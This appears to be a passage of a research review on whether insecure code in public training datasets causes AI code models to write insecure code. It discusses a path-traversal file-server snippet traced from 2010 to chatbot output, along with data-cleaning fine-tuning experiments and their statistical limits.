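Despite the title, Leon examined a release of Common Crawl rather than DeepSeek's own data. He chose Common Crawl because DeepSeek and other developers train on it, but he did not establish that DeepSeek used this release. The finding may also apply to other developers' models, since OpenAI and Anthropic name Common Crawl as a source too. However, it concerns web pages and gives no rate for code repositories or The Stack.

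Truffle Security helped companies revoke several thousand of the leaked keys, so thieves can no longer use them. But a model can still learn to write keys into programs from these pages, and from pages with expired or made-up keys, which the scan did not count and which Leon says are far more common. The scan did not test any model, but Leon thinks exposure to such pages probably contributes to insecure suggestions. He lists later training and the wording of the prompt as other influences.

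### AI-written code in the public pool

Version 1 of The Stack stops in 2022 and version 2 in 2023, when programmers were just starting to use AI assistants widely. Version 3 runs to August 2025. Newer crawls therefore collect some code that earlier models wrote, along with its flaws.

It is uncertain how much AI-written code the datasets collect. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied a new detector for AI-written code to changes made from 2022 to mid-2025 in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. The share of files it labeled as AI-written ranged from 25 percent for Java to 45 percent for TypeScript.

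The detector is too inaccurate to support these figures. It was right on 72 percent of a test set that was half human and half AI-written, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 29 percent of the human files. At that rate, it would label about 29 percent of the files in a project that had never used AI as AI-written, a larger share than it found in Java. The error rate must vary by file type, since the detector labeled only 10 percent of configuration and data files as AI-written, so there is no simple way to correct the totals.

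The human-written half of the test set also dates from 2008 to 2010, so the detector may partly have learned to tell old code from new. In some groups of languages, the AI-labeled share peaked in the third quarter of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then fell. Programmers are unlikely to have used less AI as ChatGPT became popular.

For flaw rates, the best-controlled comparison comes from Cotroneo and colleagues. They gave three models the description and first line of each human-written function and had them write the rest. These are the shares of functions that Semgrep's security rules flagged, calculated from their counts:

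| Author | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Human programmers | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 5.7% | 6.1% |

In Python, Qwen was about level with the human programmers and the other two models were somewhat worse. In Java, all three were at least twice as bad as the humans. However, the models date from 2023 and 2024, and no one had selected or corrected the output that the researchers analyzed. The human functions came from popular projects, where others had probably reviewed them. Code that a programmer accepts from an assistant and edits before publishing could be better than the model output in the table.

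Measurements of published AI code are cruder. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) reports that Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools and found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1 percent of them, with the highest rates in Python. This figure cannot be compared with the shares for human functions in the table, because a file usually contains several functions and has more chances to be flagged.

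Surikov also tested four newer Anthropic models on 26 tasks chosen because they invite serious weaknesses. CodeQL and Bandit flagged nothing in 54 percent of the first drafts from Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the four, and in 31 percent of those from Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the older Sonnet 4.6, at 35 percent compared with 47 percent. Newer models therefore still write code that analyzers flag, though they would do so less often in everyday programming than on these tasks.

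Wang and colleagues also looked at more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs and attributed over 75 percent of the vulnerabilities to human programmers. The detector labeled 25 to 45 percent of files as AI-written, so these figures are no evidence that AI code causes more than its share of registered vulnerabilities, though they depend on the same unreliable detector. The researchers also found nearly identical insecure templates in unrelated projects and suggested that shared models had spread them. But programmers pasted the same snippets into unrelated projects long before they had AI assistants, so the similarity alone doesn't establish where the templates came from.

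### Whether anyone has shown a loop

Many people worry about a feedback loop in which models write flawed code, programmers publish it, and the next models learn the flaws from it. There is reasonable evidence that AI-written security flaws reach public repositories, and large crawls very likely pick them up. To establish the loop, a researcher would also have to show that models trained on these flaws write them more often than they otherwise would have, and nobody appears to have done so.

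Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested a more extreme version of the loop in laboratory experiments, reported in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*. They had SantaCoder, a small BigCode model, write a pool of programs, trained it further on 5,000 of them, and repeated the cycle. In some runs they used every program, and in others they kept only those that passed a review. The model solved fewer programming problems at the end than at the start under every kind of review. Three other families of code models, including StarCoder2, also declined.

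Fixed external checks, such as whether a program compiles, kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline. Using the model to check its own programs worked less well over time. In the clearest case, the model accepted more and more of its programs while its results on the problems got worse.

Song and colleagues describe review with a formula that also helps in thinking about security. If p(c) is the share of a model's output that takes the form c, and r(c) is the chance that a reviewer accepts it, then its share of the next training set is

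q(c) = p(c) · r(c) / Z,

where Z rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. Take a task where 20 percent of the programs are vulnerable. If the reviewer only runs tests and the vulnerable programs pass as often as the others, their share stays at 20 percent. If the reviewer rejects half of the vulnerable programs and none of the others, it falls to 0.1 / 0.9, or 11 percent.

Sampling at a temperature below 1 would also matter, because each round of training on model output would then increase the share of whichever version, safe or unsafe, is already more common. If a model writes the unsafe version 70 percent of the time and each new model learns the exact proportions in its predecessor's output, sampling at a temperature of 0.8 raises the unsafe share to 74 percent after one round and 79 percent after two. An unsafe version that starts at 30 percent falls to 26 percent and then 21 percent.

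No experiment has measured whether this happens with real vulnerabilities. Song and colleagues tested only whether programs worked, and their models learned only from their own output, whereas a real corpus also contains old code and new human-written code. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) retrained a model on its predecessor's output for ten generations and tracked perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The results became more erratic with each generation. The researchers warn that the same process could add subtle vulnerabilities to generated code, but they did not measure any.

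## An insecure file server copied from a 2010 snippet into chatbots

In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues (2025) followed an insecure snippet from a code-sharing page in 2010 to the answers of AI chatbots. The snippet is a small file server for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. The researchers traced its copies, searched GitHub for programs that contain it and asked chatbots to write the same kind of program.

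### The flaw and two ways to fix it

A static file server sends visitors the files in one public folder, such as the pages and images of a website. The insecure version finds and sends a file like this:

```javascript
// the path in the request, for example "/logo.png"
const uri = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
// attach it to the folder the server runs in
const filename = path.join(process.cwd(), uri);
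// send whatever is there
response.write(fs.readFileSync(filename));
```

The function `path.join` joins the two parts and resolves every `..`, which means "go up one folder". If the public folder is `/home/myapp/`, a request for `/logo.png` leads to `/home/myapp/logo.png`, as intended. But a request for `/../../etc/passwd` goes up two folders and leads to `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts on a Unix system. The program never checks that the result is still inside the public folder, so an attacker can read any file that the server's own account can read. MITRE lists this weakness as path traversal, CWE-22. Because this version loads a whole file into memory before sending it, an attacker can also crash the server by requesting `/dev/urandom`, a special file that never ends.

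Mozilla's documentation site for web developers, MDN, now teaches a version with a check. The central lines of MDN's *Node.js server without a framework* amount to this:

```javascript
const filePath = path.join(STATIC_PATH, url);
const pathTraversal = !filePath.startsWith(STATIC_PATH);
```

If the joined path does not begin with the path of the public folder, the server returns "not found". This check still has a small gap because `STATIC_PATH` ends in `/static` without a trailing slash, so a file in a neighboring folder called `static-old` would pass. Comparing against `/static/` would close the gap.

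For the projects they contacted, Akhoundali and colleagues chose a cruder fix that rejects any request with two dots in a row. It usually takes five lines, works on both Windows and Unix, and doesn't require working out which folder a project is meant to publish. However, it also blocks harmless files with consecutive dots in their names.

### Fifteen years of copies

The oldest copy the researchers found is a GitHub Gist, a page for sharing a single snippet. The user ryanflorence posted it in 2010 under the title *Node.JS static file web server*, and it has 543 stars and 204 forks, which is a lot for a Gist. In 2015 the same code appeared in a community-written document on Mozilla's developer site, where it went unfixed until 2022. Late in 2015 it also appeared in a Stack Overflow answer, which users updated several times without fixing the flaw. In 2016 the code appeared under another Stack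 Overflow question, which has had over 88,000 views. The researchers report more than 758,000 views for what appears to be the first question. They also found the snippet in several Node.js courses.

These dates show the order in which the copies appeared, but not who copied from whom. The code in a course could have come from any of the earlier pages. Among the vulnerable GitHub projects that the researchers later found, the number created each year grew until 2017 and began growing again in 2019, when a popular free course came out. Akhoundali and colleagues suggest the course as a possible reason but say they would need more evidence. GitHub as a whole was also growing.

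Programmers were copying insecure code from Stack Overflow long before they had chatbots. Akhoundali and colleagues cite studies that found vulnerable snippets from the site in working software, including work by Fischer and colleagues on Android apps (2017) and by Verdi and colleagues on C++ examples (2020). A researcher can identify a copy by comparing the snippet with the finished program.

### Why nobody believed the warnings

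A commenter on the Gist called the code vulnerable in 2012. Another raised the same concern in 2014, but someone else tested the code and declared it safe. In June 2018 a user spelled out the request an attacker would send. Someone replied in March 2020 that this user evidently didn't know how `path.join` works. On Stack Overflow, a developer suspected that the 2016 answer had the flaw but could not demonstrate it, and readers went on assuming the code was safe.

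Their testing tools probably misled them. Browsers tidy an address before they send it, and so does curl, a command-line program for making web requests. Both resolve the `..` themselves, so the server never sees it:

| How the tester requests `/../../etc/passwd` | What the server receives | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, or curl with default settings | `/etc/passwd` | The server looks for `/home/myapp/etc/passwd` and reports "not found" |
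| curl with the option `--path-as-is` | `/../../etc/passwd` | The server sends the system's list of accounts |

A tester who sees "not found" will reasonably conclude that the server blocked the attack, but an attacker can use a tool that sends the path unchanged. Akhoundali posted a working curl command under the Gist fifteen years after the code first appeared.

Readers of the Gist were much better at catching a different defect. The snippet calls `path.exists`, a function that Node.js later moved, and many commenters pointed out the new name. In 2016 one of them posted a version with the new name and said the whole code was now fixed, but it still had the security hole. The outdated call stopped the program with an error on newer versions of Node.js, so anyone who ran the code on those versions noticed it, while the security hole had no effect on ordinary use.

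Better teaching material existed. *Securing against filesystem hacking exploits*, a recipe in Packt's *Node Cookbook*, has readers build a deliberately insecure file server to learn which mistakes to avoid.

### The search on GitHub

To find out how many projects had the flaw, Akhoundali and colleagues wrote a program that searched GitHub, attacked what it found and drafted repairs. GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results per query. The program therefore began with a few keywords that such a server would contain, and kept adding words to split the results into smaller groups. It collected files from 40,546 projects and narrowed them down in stages:

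| Stage | Files |
|---|---|
| Contained the keywords | 41,870 |
| Flagged by Semgrep | 8,397 |
| Started successfully in an isolated container | 4,489 |
| Gave the researchers a file from outside the public folder | 1,756 |

In the last stage, the program placed a file with random contents outside the public folder and tried to fetch it through the server. Guessing the contents is practically impossible, so a server that returned them was vulnerable. The simplest form of the attack, a row of `../`, worked on 1,749 of the 1,756.

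Of the flagged servers that started, 2,733 did not leak the file when attacked, although some of them might be vulnerable to an attack that the researchers didn't try. A count based on Semgrep alone would have been almost five times as high as the count after the attack stage.

The true number of vulnerable projects is higher than 1,756. The researchers ran by hand the 30 most popular projects that had failed to start automatically, and nine were vulnerable. They also did not count forks. The most popular affected project had more than 5,200 forks, many of which probably contain the same flaw (an orphan vulnerability).

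The researchers skipped most unpopular or abandoned projects and sent full reports to 464, of which only 63 (14 percent) fixed the flaw. Private messages to 31 very popular projects led to 13 fixes, and public proposals to the other 433 led to 50. Some maintainers replied that they used the server only for development or testing, and two took the report for spam. The researchers also generated about 1,600 patches and tested them on their own machine, which Universiteit Leiden's *Vulnerability in open-source code has been floating around for 15 years* (2025) reports as about 1,600 patched projects. Most of the vulnerable servers are presumably still on GitHub, where the next crawl for a training dataset can collect them.

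### What the chatbots wrote

Akhoundali and colleagues then tested eight chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and Microsoft's general chatbot Copilot, which is a different product from GitHub Copilot. They counted Copilot's creative, balanced and precise modes separately.

In one scenario, the researchers asked for a static file server without third-party libraries, and then asked the chatbot in the same conversation to make it secure. In the other, they asked for a secure server from the start. They repeated each scenario ten times per chatbot and attacked the resulting programs:

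| Request | Vulnerable programs out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A file server, with no mention of security | 76 | 95% |
| Follow-up request to make that server secure | 42 | 52.5% |
| A secure file server from the start | 56 | 70% |

Asking for security at the start helped, and asking in a follow-up request helped more, but even then over half of the programs leaked files. GPT-3.5 and Copilot's balanced mode never produced a secure server. Copilot's precise mode did best with the follow-up request, and its creative mode was the only system that did better when asked at the start. The modes may have used different models, but these differences within one product suggest that a chatbot's code depends on more than the public code on the subject.

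The 95 percent figure applies to one narrow task. All 80 programs were attempts at the same small server, and the ban on third-party libraries ruled out ready-made file servers, which normally include the missing check.

Chatbots asked for "secure" code also had to work out which dangers mattered. When simply asked to fix the path traversal, they changed unrelated code and sometimes introduced new vulnerabilities. Exact instructions worked far better. To repair the GitHub projects, the researchers told GPT-4 how to block the malicious requests, and it produced about 1,600 patches that passed their automatic checks, in most cases on the second attempt.

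### Models from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the file-server test on models from 2026. The closest substitute is *Newer and Bigger, but Safer*, in which de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) had 32 models from seven companies complete short programming tasks in five languages and then attacked the programs. The prompts did not mention security. On the path-traversal tasks, the leading models from OpenAI and DeepSeek did much better than their predecessors. For every other company's newest models, and for the smaller ones from OpenAI and DeepSeek, at least half of the working programs were still vulnerable. The study included no Claude models, and its tasks differed from the file server, so the result can't be compared with the 95 percent.

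Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* describes a harder test of coding agents, which work through a whole project on their own. Checkmarx, which sells security software, commissioned the study from Ilya Kabanov. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models, had to build 200 features in existing open-source projects. Programmers had originally built each feature with a vulnerability and later fixed it. In one task, an agent rebuilt a feature of Starlette, a Python web framework, and reintroduced a path traversal vulnerability that the maintainers had fixed in 2023. Across all tasks, 65 to 75 percent of working solutions contained the old vulnerability. The benchmark's designers chose features for which the insecure version is the natural one to write, so the rate in everyday programming is probably lower.

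A one-line reminder to follow good security practice raised the share of these agents' solutions that were both working and secure by only 1 to 8 percentage points. Having the agent analyze possible threats before coding raised that share from between 24 and 36 percent without help to between 43 and 49 percent, but roughly doubled the cost. On a different set of tasks, *SecureForge* (2026) found that leading models wrote vulnerable code more than 13 percent of the time even when the prompt asked for secure code and included the static analyzer's guidelines.

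Bad training data alone does not easily explain the failed attempts Kabanov reviewed. In the failures he analyzed, the agents had named the exact defense the feature needed and then left it out. Checkmarx adds that the models have probably seen the official fixes, which are also public.

### Whether the chatbots copied the snippet

Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the chatbots learned the flaw from public code, which Akhoundali described to Universiteit Leiden as "garbage in, garbage out". This is plausible given how many tutorials and projects contain the snippet, but the researchers did not inspect any model's training data. They also say they cannot tell whether the GitHub projects or the teaching material had more influence. The distinction matters for the remedy, because repairing every project on GitHub would still leave the flaw in the Stack Overflow answers and courses.

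A model could also write this server without having copied it. The program takes a path, attaches it to a folder and reads the file, which is about the shortest solution that works. A programmer who has never heard of path traversal would probably write the same thing. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) gives a Python example, in which Gemini built a file path by inserting the visitor's text directly after `images/` without checking it. Gemini can't have copied that line from a JavaScript Gist, although public Python code may well contain many like it. CodeQL reported no path-traversal vulnerability in the code IBM's watsonx wrote for the same prompt.

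Incidental details shared with the Gist would be better evidence of copying. The Gist uses port 8888 by default, reads every file in "binary" mode and prints a startup message that ends with "CTRL + C to shutdown". These details are unrelated to the flaw, so a chatbot's program that contained all three would be hard to explain without the Gist or one of its descendants. Akhoundali and colleagues report only whether their attacks worked. De Moura and colleagues come closer to such evidence. They inspected programs for unpacking archives, another task that risks path traversal, and found that the C and C++ versions reproduced an existing extraction example.

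Another approach would be to count how many file servers in a public dataset such as The Stack have the check. If a model reproduced the frequencies in its training data, it would write the unsafe version 95 percent of the time only if about 95 percent of comparable servers were unsafe. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, a share of 81 percent would be enough. The GitHub search does not provide this share, because Semgrep flagged 20 percent of the files with the right keywords, but many of the others were not file servers. Even if the share were 95 percent, only a training experiment could test whether removing the unsafe servers would change what a model writes.

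## Whether insecure training code causes insecure output

A researcher can test whether models reproduce flaws from their training data by training two copies of the same model, one on a dataset that contains the flaws and one on the same dataset without them. If the second copy writes code with fewer flaws, the flawed training code was one of the causes. Only the developer of a closed model can run this test with the model's own data, and repeating even an open model's full pretraining is expensive. Researchers therefore usually take a small open model and change only the data for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset.

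### Removing flagged functions from the training data

*Quality In, Quality Out* reports a large experiment of this kind with Python code from The Stack. The researchers extracted functions from about 24 million files and kept those with a usable written description. They trained on 4,413,130 of these functions and set aside another 551,641 for testing.

Semgrep checked the training functions against 686 rules, 582 of them for security and the rest for matters such as maintainability and good practice. It flagged 219,723 functions, or 4.98 percent, and found another 37,253 that were not valid Python. The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a small open model, one on all the functions and the other on the 4,156,154 left after they deleted the flagged and invalid ones. Both copies then received the same 551,641 test descriptions, each with the function's name and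 parameters, and wrote the rest of the function.

| | Before fine-tuning | Full data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that Semgrep flagged | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with invalid syntax | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

The model trained on the cleaned data wrote less than half as many flagged functions as the one trained on the full data, and it solved about as many programming problems.

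The researchers also report an odds ratio of 6.37, which they describe as six times higher odds of a flagged function from the full-data model. That is easy to misread. Calculated from the percentages in the table, the odds are only 2.8 times as high. The larger figure fits a paired comparison, which looks only at the descriptions where one model's function set off an alarm and the other's did not. On that reading, the results overlapped roughly like this:

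| | Cleaned-data model flagged | Cleaned-data model not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Full-data model flagged** | 8,100 | 24,100 |
| **Full-data model not flagged** | 3,800 | 515,600 |

Cleaning the training data removed about three quarters of the full-data model's flagged functions, but the cleaned-data model also wrote some flagged functions where the full-data model had not.

In one example, the description specified a hash of a vehicle's listing number. The full-data model used MD5, a hash function for which attackers can construct two inputs with the same result, while the cleaned-data model used the stronger SHA-256. Semgrep correctly flagged MD5, but an attacker would probably gain nothing from a weak hash of a listing number. Some of the experiment's other security findings are likely to be harmless in the same way.

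The syntax results show that a model also makes mistakes it did not copy. Only 0.84 percent of the training functions had invalid syntax, compared with 7.13 percent of the full-data model's functions. Deleting the invalid training functions barely helped. The full-data model also left out the parentheses when calling a method and wrote `if` statements that do the same thing whether or not the condition is true, two patterns that the researchers rarely find in human code.

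### Why security improved less than other kinds of quality

Most of Semgrep's findings in this experiment had nothing to do with security. The researchers give the total number of findings for each model and the share of each type, which makes it possible to calculate how much each type changed:

| Type of finding | Before fine-tuning | Full data | Cleaned data | Change from full to cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
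| Maintainability | 27,830 | 47,880 | 13,760 | −71% |
| Good practice | 28,580 | 18,390 | 4,620 | −75% |
| Security | 5,150 | 5,030 | 2,760 | −45% |
| Correctness | 1,120 | 1,880 | 1,280 | −32% |
| All types | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 | −69% |

Security findings fell by 45 percent, less than the 69 percent fall in all findings. About 2,760 remained, even though Semgrep had flagged none of the functions in the cleaned dataset.

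The model's pretraining is the most likely source of many of these findings. DeepSeek had already trained it on 2 trillion tokens, mostly code, and nobody removed insecure functions from that corpus for this experiment. Each fine-tuning example had at most 1,024 tokens, so the full fine-tuning dataset had at most 4.5 billion tokens, less than 0.3 percent of the pretraining corpus. Fine-tuning on this full dataset of ordinary public code changed the number of security findings only slightly, from 5,150 to 5,030. Fine-tuning on the cleaned data reduced the findings but did not eliminate them.

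The number of good examples may also matter. Almost every function calls methods and many contain `if` statements, so the cleaned dataset had a huge number of correct examples of both. Far fewer functions query a database or choose a hash function. When the researchers deleted an insecure database function, they did not replace it with a secure one, so the cleaned dataset may have held few examples of any kind for some tasks. For those tasks, the model would have had to rely on what it learned in pretraining.

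Some of the test descriptions probably also required insecure code. The researchers cleaned the training functions but left the test set unchanged, and its descriptions came from the same public code. A function called `md5_of_file` should use MD5, even if the model has learned to avoid it. The most common security problem in the training data was unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds stored objects from a file and an attacker who controls the file can run commands. If a description specifies a function that loads a file in Python's unsafe `pickle` format, a model can hardly satisfy it without writing code that is flagged as insecure.

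An experiment that also cleaned the pretraining corpus could show how much of the remainder comes from pretraining. It might show that the 45 percent understates the effect of insecure training code.

### The same analyzer cleaned the data and graded the output

The main objection to the experiment is that the researchers used Semgrep both to remove insecure patterns from the training data and to count the same patterns in the output. Any flaw for which Semgrep has no rule stayed in the training data and went uncounted in the output. Such flaws could be a large share of the total. In Firouzi and Ghafari's manual review, Semgrep found only 54 percent of the real vulnerabilities in GPT-4o's programs.

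The cleaned-data model could also have replaced flaws that Semgrep detects with flaws that it does not. For example, if the model switches from MD5 to plain SHA-256 in a function that stores passwords, Semgrep would report one fewer flaw, but the passwords would still be badly protected. SHA-256 is so fast that an attacker who steals the hashes can try billions of guesses.

False alarms seem to be a smaller problem. Two of the researchers checked 400 randomly chosen findings by hand, with a third settling disagreements, and judged 97.75 percent correct. Firouzi and Ghafari judged only 52 percent of Semgrep's alarms correct, but they were looking for exploitable vulnerabilities. Most findings in this experiment concerned simpler matters, such as a file opened without a stated text encoding, so the 97.75 percent figure is a poor measure of the accuracy of the security findings.

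The objection limits what the experiment shows about overall security, but it does not undermine the causal result. Both models were tested with the same rules and descriptions, so a false alarm or a missing rule could not by itself explain the difference between them. Removing certain patterns from the training data made the model write them less often, which is what the third premise requires, at least for flaws visible as patterns in the code. Finding out whether the programs also became harder to attack would require grading them with a different analyzer or attacking them, as Akhoundali and colleagues did with the file servers.

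The researchers report only one training run for each dataset, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs on identical data. They also did not remove an equal number of harmless functions to check whether a smaller dataset changes the output by itself. Neither gap is likely to explain a 69 percent fall after removing only 6 percent of the functions. However, the result comes from one small model and one language, and developers of current models add much more training after pretraining, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

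### A smaller experiment with one security difference

*Taught by the Flawed* describes a similar test with much weaker results. The researchers fine-tuned CodeT5, an older open code model, on 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet. They trained a second copy on the 106,846 functions left after removing everything Bandit flagged. Then they gave both copies five short tasks that are easy to do insecurely, such as encrypting a string or running a shell command.

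Most of the output was unusable. For the encryption task, both models wrote the same kind of parameter check more than 40 times and never encrypted anything. For the shell command task, one model repeated a pair of lines 54 times. Both models failed to evaluate an expression, and both loaded data from a file correctly and safely. They differed only on the database task, where the model trained on the full dataset inserted the username into the SQL command by string formatting and the one trained on the cleaned dataset used placeholders.

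A cleaned dataset should discourage this vulnerable idiom, so the difference is in the expected direction. But it is a single difference, and the safer query did not work either, because the model kept repeating its conditions. The researchers submitted every task three times and got the same answer each time, so the extra runs added no information. A slightly different dataset or another training run could have changed the result of one task by chance. The researchers describe their evidence as weak.

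### Rewriting code smells

*Clean Code, Better Models* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on code smells, signs of poor design that make a program harder to read or maintain, such as unclear names, overlong parameter lists and code that never runs. None of the ten smells it studied is a security weakness, but the experiment still tests whether models learn poor coding practices from training code.

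They started with the Python part of CodeSearchNet, in which the analyzer SonarQube found about 203,000 smells. Rather than delete the affected functions, they had the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rewrite them, which removed 91.6 percent of the smells. They then fine-tuned three models on the original dataset and, separately, on the rewritten one. Each version wrote 1,000 functions, in which SonarQube counted these smells:

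| Model | Before fine-tuning | Original data | Rewritten data | Change from original to rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 152 | 159 | 62 | −61% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 137 | 167 | 34 | −80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 126 | 154 | 26 | −83% |

The result held for all three models. Fine-tuning on the original data had the opposite effect, making each model slightly worse. Most of the smells were badly formed names, but the others fell too, by 58 to 80 percent depending on the model.

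Xue and colleagues used SonarQube both to find the smells and to grade the output, so the objection about using one analyzer twice applies here too. The rewritten dataset, unlike the original, contained code by a capable model, so the three models may have improved because they learned that model's general style rather than because the smells were gone. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a third dataset in which the same model rewrote functions without removing the smells.

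Rewriting has an advantage over deletion because it replaces each bad example with a better one for the same task. This may be why rewriting had such a large effect, though the two experiments measured such different things that their percentages are not comparable. Rewriting can also introduce new errors. In 50 projects with working tests, about 9 percent of the rewrites changed what the code did.

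### Training on vulnerable code

Researchers can also run the experiment in the other direction and add vulnerable code. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, did this with ordinary public code in a preliminary test. They ran CodeQL on 6 million scripts from The Stack and collected those with one of five common weaknesses. From each script they removed the vulnerable function, and they fine-tuned a model to fill the gap with the original vulnerable code. To measure the effect, they removed random functions from 1,000 scripts that CodeQL considered secure and had the model complete them. These are the shares of completed scripts that CodeQL found vulnerable:

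| Weakness | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 3.4% | 38.2% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 3.2% | not reported |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 0.0% | not reported |

Tran and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on public vulnerable code did not significantly raise the rates of the last three weaknesses. That conclusion would count against the third premise if it is right, but their figures support it poorly. They give no results after fine-tuning for SQL injection or command injection, and they found too few scripts vulnerable to command injection to train on. Cross-site scripting rose from 0.5 to 2.3 percent. If both figures refer to 1,000 scripts, that is an increase from 5 to 23, which is more than chance would normally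 produce. The increase is still small in absolute terms, which may be what they meant.

They attribute the weak results to the quality of public code, in which vulnerable examples are few and come from very different programs. This could plausibly explain why a model would learn some weaknesses better than others. The model may also have had few chances to make the mistake in the test, because a randomly chosen function seldom produces a web page, where cross-site scripting could occur.

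For input validation and path traversal, the experiment supports the claim that insecure training code causes insecure output. But its dataset was extreme, because every function the model had to complete was vulnerable. In the training data for *Quality In, Quality Out*, Semgrep flagged only about 1 percent of functions for security. The rise to 38 percent shows that a model can learn a weakness from public code, but not how much it learns from the usual mix of secure and insecure code.

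Tran and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model only with the original, not with a copy fine-tuned on secure functions, so part of the change could have come from fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning can change the code a model writes even when the training data contains no code. In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder on online comments, then had the models solve the HumanEval problems. Bandit and Pylint flagged 16 percent more problems after training on harmless comments and 34 percent more after training on toxic ones, although the programs worked as well as before.

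The comments contained no insecure functions to copy, so insecure training code cannot be the only reason a model gets worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary language weakens what a model has learned about secure code. However, the HumanEval problems are short exercises with little opportunity for serious vulnerabilities, and Pylint also reports problems unrelated to security. A 16 percent increase would raise the 3.4 percent for input validation to about 4 percent, so a side effect of this size could not explain a rise to 38 percent. The side effect could matter much more when a researcher finds a small change and has no comparison model.

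Deliberately planted vulnerable code can have the same effect as ordinary flawed code. *Quality In, Quality Out* describes an earlier experiment by Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues in which models wrote more vulnerable code as the number of vulnerable functions in a small training set increased.

### Showing a model vulnerable code in the prompt

Some early studies tested finished products instead of retraining a model. In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan gave GitHub Copilot prompts based on known bugs to see whether it would write the bug or the fix. According to He and colleagues, Copilot repeated the vulnerable version more often than the fixed one.

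That result would be expected if the model had learned the bug from the original file, but there are other possible explanations. A programmer made the mistake at that point in the program, so the surrounding code may lead to it whether a person or a model writes the next line. OpenAI had not published Copilot's training data, so outsiders could not check which version the model had seen, or how often. Exact copying also appears to be rare. *Quality In, Quality Out* cites research by Ciniselli and colleagues in which models seldom reproduced training code word for word.

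Wu and colleagues used a more controlled version of this approach to test whether models pick up vulnerabilities from code they are shown. They selected 200 vulnerable functions from BigVul, a collection of real C and C++ vulnerabilities and their fixes. They showed six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, either the vulnerable function or the fixed one and asked them to write new code. Both versions came with the same set of instructions, which ranged from loosely following the example's style to copying its patterns exactly.

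Showing the models the vulnerable function instead of the fixed one raised the rate of vulnerable output by only 1.0 to 5.5 percent, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the models did not learn vulnerabilities from the prompt. About 45 percent of the output was vulnerable even without a vulnerable example, most often because of buffer overflows and other memory errors. Showing the models the fixed function did not make their output more secure.

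The test was too small to rule out a modest effect. With 200 functions in each group and a rate of about 45 percent, chance can produce a difference of almost ten percentage points. On average, a model produced 48 vulnerabilities that appeared only after the vulnerable example and 31 that appeared only after the fixed one. The first number is about 50 percent larger than the second, although the researchers treat them as balanced. The models may well have learned a little from the vulnerable examples.

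Even if a bad example in a prompt has no effect on a model's output, the model could still have learned the same habit from years of public code. A prompt affects one answer and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, while training adjusts the parameters after each batch of examples. A common idiom may appear in many thousands of those examples, so its effect builds up and carries over to every later answer.

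The two groups of prompts also differed less than the comparison suggests, because a security fix often changes only a line or two. The functions come from public projects, so many of them were probably already in the models' training data. If so, another exposure to a vulnerable function would have added little new information.

These models also behaved differently from Codex in 2021, which wrote worse programs after buggy examples. Codex mainly continued the text it was given, while the newer models had much more training in following instructions and giving good answers. That training may have made them less likely to imitate a bad example, but it did not remove the weaknesses they already had, as the 45 percent shows.

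### How much of the research tests a cause

Training experiments are unusual, judging by He and colleagues' review of 114 papers. The reviewers found 67 papers that link a property of the training data to a property of the output, and ten of these link vulnerable training code to insecure output.

At least three of the ten papers in that group did not test the connection, because they did not change the training data. Jahanshahi and Mockus counted vulnerable files in The Stack v2 but did not train or test a model. In OpenAI's Codex paper, the researchers changed the prompts. Asare and colleagues studied Copilot as a finished product. The other seven papers may not all have changed the training data either. The review gives no total for causal studies and says only that few papers isolate one property of a dataset while keeping the model the same.

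The groups also leave out some relevant evidence. He and colleagues list *Quality In, Quality Out* under invalid code and cite only the small improvement in syntax. They don't mention the 45 percent fall in security findings, perhaps because it has to be calculated. They finished collecting papers in February 2026, so the review also omits later experiments.

More than half of the links in the review concern whether programs work, and some of the best-controlled experiments are in this area. In one, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues continued a model's pretraining on 50 billion tokens, keeping the model, the amount of data and the training settings the same. When they removed code that did not compile, the model solved more programming problems.

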